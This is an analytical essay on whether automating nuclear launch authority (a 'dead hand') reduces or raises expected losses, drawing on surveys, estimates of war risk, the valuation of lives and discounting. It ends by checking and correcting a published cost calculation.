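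In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Among MPs, automation cut support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call effects of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest. Much of the effect came simply from making the threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of respondents thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent did after an explicit threat, automated or not.

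Automation made the MPs readier to back down but, oddly, no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have found it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The experiments didn't test either explanation. A sample of 117 MPs could also have been too small to detect a real effect of a few points on credibility.

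These results are weak evidence about whether a dead hand would prevent a nuclear first strike. In the hypothetical scenario, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest. People have good reason to doubt such a threat, so automation could make it more believable. MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at only 38.5 per cent when humans controlled the launch. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already easier to believe, so automation can add less to its credibility.

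Schwartz and Horowitz also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. The experiments therefore assume the knowledge, and much of the belief, that a real state would have to create. An analyst who took 12.3 points as the gain in deterrence would be relying on the public's reaction to a different threat, under unusually favourable conditions. The 0.6 points for MPs come from people closer to real decisions, but concern the same threat that the public was asked about.

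### How likely nuclear war is from all causes

To estimate how many attacks delegation would prevent, an analyst would need to know how many there would otherwise be, as well as the percentage it would prevent. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. Hellman rules out 10 per cent a year because the chance of surviving 60 years would then be less than 1 in 500. He also rules out 0.1 per cent, at which present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. One crisis like that of 1962 in 66 years implies about 15 over those 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

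The argument against 10 per cent is strong, but the one against 0.1 per cent depends on how likely a crisis is to lead to war. If the chance is one in three, Kennedy's lower figure, the chance of at least one war in 15 crises is 99.8 per cent. With Bundy's figure of 1 in 100, it is only 14 per cent, so this argument gives someone who agrees with Bundy no reason to reject 0.1 per cent.

The largest expert survey gives lower figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (forecasters with outstanding records) about the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The paper also converts older forecasts to annual rates,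 including those from a 2005 survey of security experts for Senator Richard Lugar and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Estimate | Event | Probability a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
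| 2022 tournament, experts | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.06% |

The figures for the 2024 survey assume a constant risk until 2045, and those for the tournament use its forecasts for 2030. Hellman's estimate is about four times that of the experts in the 2024 survey, even though he counts only full-scale wars and they also count smaller ones.

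The medians also understate the mean estimates, which are needed to calculate expected loss. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5 per cent or more, so their mean must be at least about 6 per cent and could be much higher. The median among 401 members of the public was 10 per cent. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes an article that gives the same 5 and 1 per cent figures, so an analyst shouldn't count it as a second survey.

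More recent work has added evidence that forecasters disagree, but no better estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how imagined crises would escalate, and found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty". It also notes that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

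Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 geopolitical experts for *Welcome to 2036*, and 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. This is a share of respondents, not the probability of nuclear use. Misreading it as a ten-year probability would give an annual probability of about 2.5 per cent.

These figures cover more than *a*, the rate of deliberate attacks on the state considering delegation. They include wars between other countries and wars that begin with a mistaken launch, which the formula already counts under *m*. Experts in the 2024 survey typically put the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from a war between Russia and NATO at 20 to 25 per cent. A quarter of the 0.25 per cent annual risk is about 0.06 per cent a year, which still includes mistaken launches and wars in which NATO uses nuclear weapons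 first.

Delegation can look far too attractive if an analyst mistakes the total for *a*. Suppose delegation prevents a tenth of attacks, an attack and a mistaken launch do equal damage, and retaliating after an attack has no value. If *a* is 1 per cent a year, delegation could add one mistaken launch in 1,000 years and still break even. If *a* is 0.06 per cent a year, the limit is one in about 16,000 years, and at the earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is one in 100,000 years.

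The survey also provides a check on the fault tree for mistaken launches. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of an inadvertent attack, as defined by Barrett and colleagues, before 2030. The median was 1.3 per cent for experts and 0.1 per cent for superforecasters. The fault tree's median of 0.9 per cent a year would give about 5 per cent over the same period, for the United States and Russia alone. Both groups' estimates are well below the model's, but they are judgements and don't show which step of the model is wrong.

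### How rivals might react

An analyst can't hold the attack rate fixed when modelling a change to the launch system, because other governments will respond to the change. Estimates of risk already influence policy. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report that American intelligence in 2022 saw a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, and that this fear apparently led Washington to warn Moscow of the consequences.

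A working dead hand could make a surprise attack less tempting, because killing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. But an attack may become more likely before the system works, because a government that justifies the project by saying it might be unable to retaliate is telling its adversaries that it is vulnerable. Rethink Priorities points out that a belief in weak retaliatory forces can invite a first strike even if the belief is wrong. If the attack rate doubled during three years of construction and then fell to 10 per cent below its original level, the system would have to operate for 30 years to offset the added risk, even without counting any mistaken launches.

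In a crisis, a rival that fears the machine will launch by mistake has one more reason to strike first, which is Ellsberg's critical risk. It might also try to disable the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. A rival that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it can disable the dead hand may no longer fear it.

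Rivals may also copy the system. Suppose another state installs a machine that, like the first state's, adds one mistaken launch in 100,000 years. If retaliation has no value after an attack, delegation must then reduce attacks by 20 per cent, rather than 10, for the first state to break even. One error could also lead to a full exchange, because the second machine would be responding to real explosions.

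A rival that only pretends to have an automated launch system could also do damage. Its claim might lead other states to build real systems, or encourage the rival to use the threat for conquest, as in the Estonia scenario. Automated threats could then make surprise attacks rarer but crises more common. Suppose a fifth of the 1 in 10,000 annual risk of attack comes from calm periods and the rest from crises. If delegation halved the calm-period risk but made crises 50 per cent more common, the total risk would rise by 30 per cent.

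Few people have estimated the net effect. In the Rethink Priorities notes, Oliver Guest guessed that military uses of AI short of a transformative system would make nuclear war about 30 per cent more likely over 30 years. He attributed roughly 30 per cent of that increase to delegated launch authority, or a 9 per cent rise in the total risk. He stressed that the numbers were subjective and did not come from a formal model.

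Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about a related policy, under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess AI in NC3 and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. None of the respondents in the analysis thought it would raise the risk. The question covered much more than automatic launch, so we can't use the answers to set a₁, but they suggest that few of these experts expect high-risk AI in NC3 to prevent more wars than it causes.

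## Putting a value on the losses

The earlier cost tables gave nuclear losses in arbitrary units, with A and D five times F. These units are enough to compare two launch arrangements because they cancel out of the break-even formula, and deaths would work equally well. Hellman ranks two dangers by expected deaths, estimating that a nuclear terrorist attack would probably kill fewer than 100,000 people and a full-scale nuclear war more than a billion. War is therefore the greater risk unless it is at least 10,000 times less likely. An analyst needs a money value once an option costs money, as extra submarines or the automated system itself would.

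Monetary estimates of the damage from a nuclear war differ by orders of magnitude. This is partly because analysts disagree about how many people a war would kill, but more because they differ in whose deaths they count and the value they assign to each one.

### Deaths from blast, fallout and famine

Nuclear explosions kill immediately through blast, heat and radiation. Scouras thinks researchers understand blast fairly well, because American weapons research concentrated on damage to military targets. They know less about fire, which is hard to predict, and about electromagnetic pulses, which might cause minor disturbances or bring down the whole electric grid.

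Fallout is the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion, especially one near the ground, throws into the air. There are good models of how it forms and spreads, but the number of deaths depends on the weather and on how many people find shelter or leave in time. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, did not evaluate fallout. Scouras concludes that analysts can estimate only a lower bound on the consequences of a nuclear war.

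The largest death tolls come from famine. Burning cities release soot, and very intense fires can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail in the cold. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers simulated these effects for six possible nuclear wars, three of which appear below.

| War | Warheads | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
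|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies, Russia and China | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine estimates in the last column depend heavily on what people and governments do after the war. The modellers assumed that international food trade would stop, that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people, and that each country would feed as many of its people as it could while the rest starved. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none at home and gave people all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even after the 47-million-tonne war. The number of warheads used is also uncertain. The National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000, and they consider states more likely to use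 about half their arsenals than all of them.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a dispute that has mostly followed institutional lines since the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories, such as Livermore and Los Alamos, think it unlikely. The published studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. That depends on how much of a modern city burns, whether the fires merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke rises and how much rain removes on the way up.

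Ross stresses that the laboratories benefit from an ambitious nuclear weapons policy. This is a good reason to check their work independently, but it doesn't show whose fire model is right. The National Academies did no modelling and largely avoided ranking the rival studies. They found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to precise effects on society. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

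Until the famine toll is better known, an analyst needs to average the possibilities, as with attack rates. If 5 billion famine deaths and none are equally likely, the average is 2.5 billion, still far above the direct deaths. Shulman and Thornley assume in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. Shulman's own estimate is lower because he expects fewer warheads, less risk of severe cooling and more successful emergency measures, but he and Thornley still put the expected toll in the billions.

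Soot also affects the value of retaliation. Some climate scientists use the term "self-assured destruction" for the possibility that even a successful first strike would starve the attacker. Retaliation could also starve the retaliating state. If an attack had already put 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and retaliation raised the total to 150 million, the number of people without food would roughly double, and some of them would be the retaliating state's own survivors. In the earlier formula F = S − wK, S could then be negative, and failed retaliation would be the better outcome even for an analyst who gives foreign lives no weight.

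### One war at several prices

Suppose a war kills 100 million Americans, 100 million people in other countries under attack, and 1 billion people elsewhere through famine.

The lost-output method values the dead by what they would have produced, which for Americans is about $90,000 per person a year. Economists discount future amounts, giving them less weight than present ones. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets the standard British rate at 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 30 years of output count as 18.4 years.

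This method assigns no value to retired people and little to the poor. It also assumes that survivors keep producing as before, but whether they can depends on what the attack hits. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, considered an attack aimed only at American nuclear forces. It predicted "enormous economic loss" but at most slight damage to the country's capacity for growth. An attack on economic targets would be far more likely to create bottlenecks that held back recovery, so two wars with the same death toll could destroy very different amounts of output.

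The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,420 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they spend $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. Economists estimate the VSL from surveys and from behaviour such as buying bicycle helmets or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages.

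The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, values updated in 2026) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* recommends $8.5 million for the United States and $2.7 million as a world average, in 2022 dollars. The table applies these values to the same war.

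| What the analyst counts | Damage, trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One year's output of the Americans killed | 9 |
| Thirty years of that output, discounted | 166 |
| American deaths at the OECD's US value | 850 |
| American deaths at the Department of Transportation's value | 1,420 |
| All 1.2 billion deaths at the OECD's world average | 3,240 |
| All 1.2 billion deaths at the Department of Transportation's value | 17,040 |

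The highest figure is about 1,900 times the lowest, although the war is the same in every row. A price of $50 trillion for a nuclear war is less than the Americans killed would have produced in six years.

The OECD's values differ between countries because richer people pay more for safety. By default, it advises scaling the value to each country's income, and its figure for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million. On that basis, a billion famine deaths in poorer countries would cost $1,000 trillion, compared with $8,500 trillion at the American value. But the OECD also says analysts might use a single value for policies that affect many countries, such as policies on air pollution or climate change. A nuclear famine seems to fit that exception well, since most people at risk would have had no part in the decision to launch.

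*EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on deaths avoided when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone. Fortune (2026) puts the agency's earlier value at about $11.7 million and describes the new one as zero. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency explained the change by saying that the money figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. Omitting the value has the same effect on a cost-benefit total as setting it at zero, although the two are different judgments.

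An analyst can ask what people would pay to avoid a small increase in the war's probability, rather than price the war as a whole. Suppose delegation adds one mistaken launch every 100,000 years, and that launch leads to this war. Each American's annual risk of death would rise by 1 in 340,000. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, avoiding that increase is worth about $42 a year per person, or $14.2 billion nationally. That annual total exceeds the price of a new American missile submarine, which is roughly $10 billion.

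Dividing $1,420 trillion by 100,000 gives the same $14.2 billion. But people could pay $42, while $1,420 trillion is about 46 years of American output.

### Why a small risk and a dead society need different prices

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from choices about tiny risks and makes little sense for large ones. At the same rate, someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk and $14.2 million to avoid certain death. Most people don't have that much, so they could pay at most everything they own. If someone instead offered them money to die, many would refuse any sum. Whether people are buying safety or selling it makes little difference when the risk is tiny, but when it is large, the value they place on it could be anything from their savings to infinity.

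Deaths on this scale also destroy things that individual deaths leave intact. When a driver dies in a crash, the hospitals, courts and shops remain, and most of the people who knew the driver usually survive. If 100 million people die in a few weeks, the survivors lose much of what made their own lives worth living. The total loss could be far greater than the combined loss from 100 million separate deaths.

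Taking the income adjustment literally would instead lower the figure. The OECD scales the VSL in proportion to income, so the lives of survivors whose incomes had fallen by 90 per cent would be valued at a tenth as much. The more completely a war ruined the economy, the lower the value of each later famine death would be. Using pre-war incomes avoids this absurd result, but the total is then more than anyone could pay. It can still serve as a weight in a calculation about small probabilities.

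### Could nuclear war end humanity?

An existential loss is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. Scouras says nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. He reviews four ways in which people have thought it might cause extinction:

- In 1942, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible, and more than 1,000 nuclear tests have since taken place.
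- In the 1950s, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as it does in the novel *On the Beach*. Researchers later found that its effects were limited in area and duration.
- In the 1970s and early 1980s, the fear was that nuclear explosions would destroy the ozone layer.
- The current concern is nuclear winter, the cooling that soot would cause. Scouras says few scientists seem to consider it an extinction threat.

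He concludes that there is no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. The 2022 famine model partly supports this, since even in the largest war it simulates, about a billion people still have food, and Australia does better than most countries.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a higher risk. Shulman and Thornley report that he puts the chance over the next century at 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war and 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. These estimates imply that about one full-scale war in 50 would be existential. Ord and Scouras disagree partly because they use different definitions. Ord includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, while Scouras asks mainly whether humans would survive. Scouras agrees that a nuclear war could set civilisation back by centuries. They still disagree about whether the survivors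 would eventually rebuild, and nobody has good evidence about that.

Scouras is also more confident in ruling out extinction than his other conclusions allow. He calls knowledge of nuclear effects "woefully inadequate" for a full assessment and warns that the true consequences may be much worse than the lower bounds. With that much uncertainty, he can call extinction improbable but can't justify giving it a probability of zero. If the calculation counts future generations, the difference between zero and a very small probability can determine the result.

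### Pricing extinction

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put a price on human extinction to assess whether a particle collider was worth running, given a remote chance that it would destroy the earth. He used $600 trillion, a figure he meant to be conservative. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year.

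Posner's $600 trillion price for extinction comes to $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people alive at the time. At the OECD's world average, the lives of today's 8 billion people are worth $21,600 trillion, 36 times as much. Combining figures from different authors can therefore produce nonsense. For example, an analyst who used Posner's price for extinction and the Department of Transportation's value for American deaths would conclude that losing 100 million Americans was more than twice as bad as losing everyone.

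Counting future generations changes the total far more. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size, with people living to 80. About 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion over the whole period. If the war in the example has a 1 in 50 chance of causing extinction, the expected loss of future lives is 2 trillion, about 1,700 times the 1.2 billion deaths in the war. At the OECD's world average value per life, the damage is about $5.4 million trillion, or 600,000 times the first row of the table.

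Under these assumptions, future lives account for most of the damage unless the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 83,000. Scouras may well think it is lower than that, but no existing evidence could establish odds so precisely.

### How discounting shrinks the future

Discounting can reduce these totals to roughly the losses from the war itself. HM Treasury builds its 3.5 per cent rate from three parts: 0.5 per cent for people's preference for having things sooner, 1 per cent for catastrophic risks that appraisals normally leave out, and 2 per cent because people will be richer in future. For effects on life and health, it drops the last part and uses a rate of 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

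The Treasury's health and standard discount rates both decline after 30 years. A death 100 years from now counts as about 28 per cent of a death today at the health rate, and 5 per cent at the standard rate. If the health rate stayed at 1.5 per cent for ever, all future years together would count as about 67 years, and the 100 trillion future people as 6.7 billion. A 1 in 50 chance of losing them would then add about 11 per cent to the damage from the war. Without discounting, it would multiply the damage by more than 1,000.

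Each part of the 1.5 per cent discount rate is open to challenge when the loss is extinction. The Treasury cites the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which found it ethically indefensible to apply a pure preference for the present to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future. For appraisals that run beyond 50 years, the Treasury requires a second calculation without that preference. The allowance for catastrophe is a problem because an analyst comparing launch policies has already estimated the chance of nuclear war, and discounting for it again would count it twice.

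Removing both parts leaves a discount rate of zero for lives, but humanity still might not last another million years. A better discount rate is the analyst's own estimate of the yearly chance that something else ends humanity first. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected future is 1,000 years long and contains 100 billion lives. A 1 in 50 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 2 billion lives. This is more than the deaths from the war itself, but not so many more that those deaths become negligible.

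### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some common assumptions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, requires the distribution of losses to have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. It also requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as people become poorer.

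Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a catastrophe cuts consumption to a tenth, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it cuts it to a hundredth, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it cuts it to a thousandth, and so on. Economists often assume that a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls to a hundredth. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives 1, then 10, then 100, so each less likely disaster adds ten times as much as the one before. The sum grows without limit, which seems to imply that society should give up almost anything for a little protection.

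Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people have little data about a danger, because they can't rule out extreme possibilities. This applies to nuclear war. He also recognised that some limit must apply in practice, such as a value of statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The estimated loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would have to be willing to give up almost everything to avoid even the smallest chance of losing all consumption, and their behavior shows that they aren't. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if there is a limit on how valuable a dollar can become, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. These replies avoid an infinite expected loss,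 but an analyst still has to choose the limit.

A mistaken launch and a failure of deterrence could both lead to unlimited losses. If both losses are infinite, comparing expected losses can't show whether delegation makes matters better or worse, even when one outcome is a thousand times more likely than the other. An analyst therefore has to set a finite limit on losses, apply the same limit to both outcomes, and check whether changing it changes which option is preferred.

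### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Pindyck found in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't value protection against each one separately and add up the results. Paying to avoid one leaves less money for avoiding the others, and removing one threat changes the value of removing the next.

Suppose society would give up half its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and averting each costs 40 per cent of whatever consumption remains. Considered separately, both projects are worth doing. Under the same assumption about the value of a dollar as in the previous example, the quantity that adds up across catastrophes is

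1/(1 − w) − 1

where w is the share of consumption that society would give up. For each catastrophe this is 1, so for both it is 2, which corresponds to giving up 67 per cent of consumption rather than 100. Once society has averted one catastrophe, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other. That would cost 40 per cent, so society should avert one and accept the risk of the other.

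This matters when an analyst values the damage from nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters at decades of output each, then uses those figures to justify separate programmes. It matters much less for a single decision about delegation, because the $14.2 billion annual cost in the earlier example is about 0.05 per cent of the American economy, too little to change what a dollar is worth.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

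Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on prevention without putting a price on extinction or counting future generations. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. The package includes a commitment to keep AI systems out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

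They assume that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. If such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, the reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost.

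This calculation largely avoids the scaling problem because the package reduces each American's annual risk of death by about 1 in 18,000, which is close to the risk reductions economists use to derive the value of a statistical life. It also doesn't depend on placing a high value on the lives of people not yet born, because about 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

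The weak point is the assumed risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, but neither number comes from a model. At their cautious prices, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the margin is smaller than it appears from the dollar totals. The total also combines three dangers, and most of the money goes to pandemics, so it doesn't show that each nuclear measure is worthwhile.

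They also explain why they don't rely on future generations. If losing the future were overwhelmingly bad, governments would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. They might have to build self-sustaining underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. Voters would not support this for long. Posner noticed the same difficulty in 2004. Ord replies in *The Precipice* (2020) that, even without counting future people, concern about extinction can come from what the living owe to past generations, who built something that only their successors can continue. This debt could justify more spending than people's interest in their own safety does, without demanding unlimited sacrifice.

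Shulman and Thornley's method is more useful here when applied to nuclear war alone. Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent risk per century is about 0.05 per cent a year. If a full-scale war would kill five in nine Americans, a measure that cut its probability by one hundredth would save about 940 American lives a year in expectation, worth about $13 billion a year at the Department of Transportation's current value. Shulman and Thornley think all the nuclear measures they propose would together cost no more than $10 billion over ten years.

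A measure that raised the probability by one hundredth would do $13 billion of harm a year. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures they list.

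## Combining the figures: a published calculation checked and varied

Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, part of an undated website, puts a yearly dollar cost on mistaken launches and failed retaliation under several countries' launch arrangements. It estimates that the Soviet arrangement, which includes a dead hand, costs less than half as much as the American one, which doesn't. Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* names Ozzie Gooen as the main author, with substantial help from the language model Claude. It describes the numbers as illustrative and unvalidated, and warns that Claude may have made up some details. The estimate is unofficial, but the calculation is short enough to check line by line.

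The method is a standard expected-cost calculation, and Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* cautions that the answer is "only as good as your estimates." Gooen puts the cost of a mistaken launch (D) at $50 trillion, the cost of a failed retaliation (F) at $10 trillion, and the current chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 10,000 a year. He calculates mD + a(1 − r)F, in the notation of the annual-cost formula, which leaves out the damage from the attack itself.

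### The inputs and totals

Gooen multiplies five probabilities to get the rate of mistaken launches for the United States, and four to get the rate for the Soviet Union's dead hand alone.

| American order | Estimate | Soviet dead hand | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe a false alarm, per year | 0.01 | Sensors falsely detect a nuclear explosion, per year | 0.001 |
| The president orders a launch | 0.10 | Contact with the leadership fails at the same time | 0.05 |
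| The chain of command doesn't refuse | 0.70 | The system is armed | 0.10 |
| The code locks fail or someone bypasses them | 0.01 | Nobody stops it in time | 0.50 |
| Both members of a two-person crew comply | 0.30 | | |
| **Product** | **0.0000021** | **Product** | **0.0000025** |

The Soviet leadership could also order a mistaken launch in the normal way. Gooen has no separate estimate for that, so he uses the American figure, rounds it to 0.000002, and adds it to the dead hand's rate.

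To estimate the chance that retaliation fails, he assumes that an attack on the United States has a 30 per cent chance of killing the president before an order goes out and a 20 per cent chance of destroying communications. He adds a 5 per cent chance that crews don't carry out the order and a 5 per cent chance of technical failure. Retaliation then works with probability 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 50.5 per cent, and fails 49.5 per cent of the time. The Soviet chain also fails about half the time, but the dead hand fails in only one in ten of those cases, so Soviet retaliation fails about 5 per cent of the time.

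| Arrangement | Mistaken launches per million years | Yearly cost | Retaliation fails after an attack | Yearly cost | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1 | $105 million | 49.5% | $495 million | $600 million |
| Soviet Union | 4.5 | $225 million | 5% | $50 million | $275 million |
| Britain | 42 | $210 million | 30.5% | $305 million | $515 million |
| France | not given | $120 million | not given | $400 million | $520 million |

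### Checking the arithmetic

The American and Soviet figures are correct, given the inputs, but the British mistaken-launch cost is too low by a factor of ten. Gooen estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a submarine commander wrongly concludes Britain has been destroyed, a 60 per cent chance that the prime minister's letter orders retaliation, and a 70 per cent chance that the commander obeys. The product is 0.000042 a year, which multiplied by $50 trillion gives $2.1 billion rather than the published $210 million. The correction raises the British total to $2.4 billion, four times the American total, and moves Britain from third place to first.

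Comparing the British and American figures in the table would have revealed this error. Britain's rate of mistaken launches is 20 times the American rate, so if each launch costs the same, Britain's cost can't be only twice as high. Nobody can check the French figures, because their inputs weren't published.

The website also gives two very different estimates of what happens once a false alarm reaches the leadership. Gooen puts the chance of escalation at about 45 per cent if Petrov had reported an attack in 1983, cites unnamed experts, and concludes that Petrov's judgement was worth $22.5 trillion. The American calculation implies that a believed false alarm leads to a launch with probability 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.01 × 0.30, or about 1 in 4,800. The two situations aren't identical, but the first probability is more than 2,000 times the second, which suggests that at least one of the estimates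 is wrong.

### Checking the structure

The error is in the American chain, which multiplies together safeguards against two different accidents. In a mistaken launch, a president who believes a false alarm gives a genuine order, while in an unauthorised launch, somebody fires without one. The code locks (permissive action links) and the two-person rule exist to prevent unauthorised launches. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that prevent deliberate launches "except when directed by competent authority." A president deceived by a false alarm is still a competent authority, and the crews would receive valid codes.

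The mistaken-launch calculation should therefore stop after the chain of command:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0007 a year

That is one mistaken launch about every 1,400 years, at a cost of $35 billion a year rather than $105 million. Even the 0.70 may overestimate the safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers who doubted its legality would be more likely to consult the president and seek changes than to refuse. If they never refused, the cost would be $50 billion a year.

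Unauthorised launches belong on a separate branch, joined to this one by an OR gate. If someone attempted one every 100 years, the locks and the two-person rule would reduce the rate to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.00003 a year. That would add $1.5 billion to the yearly cost.

The corrected rate is also closer to other estimates. Half of the fault tree's median for the United States and Russia together is 0.0045 a year, about six times the corrected rate and more than 2,000 times the published one.

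This correction does little to weaken the case for the dead hand, because the Soviet normal chain is a copy of the American one and needs the same correction. The American total rises to $35.5 billion and the Soviet total to $35.2 billion. The gap between them goes from $325 million to $320 million, and Gooen's rounding accounts for the change. As a share of the American total, the dead hand's saving falls from more than half to under 1 per cent. An error that affects both options equally can make the estimates of risk badly wrong without changing which option has the lower total.

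Another structural error does affect the choice. Gooen assumes that the dead hand is armed only 10 per cent of the time, which reduces its mistaken launches by a factor of ten. But he calculates retaliation as though it were always armed. If attacks came at random times, it would be switched off for nine in ten of them. Soviet retaliation would then fail 45.5 per cent of the time, and the Soviet total would be $680 million, more than the American $600 million.

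Attacks are more likely in a crisis, which is also when leaders would arm the system. If it were armed for four attacks in five, the Soviet total would be $365 million. The dead hand keeps its advantage as long as it is armed for at least 28 per cent of attacks. That seems likely if war follows a visible crisis, but less likely for a surprise attack on the leadership, which is the usual argument for having a dead hand.

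### Changing one assumption at a time

Once the arithmetic and structure are sound, an analyst varies the inputs. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) does this for an imaginary public service project with a net value of £582,000. With everything else unchanged, raising equipment costs by 20 per cent lowers the value to £507,000, and raising them by 40 per cent lowers it to £432,000, which is still positive.

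The next table does the same for the launch calculation, dividing and multiplying each input by ten. It keeps the published figures, including the misplaced locks, so the results can be compared with the totals of $600 million and $275 million.

| Input | At a tenth: US / Soviet, $ million | At ten times: US / Soviet, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistaken launch | 506 / 73 | 1,545 / 2,300 |
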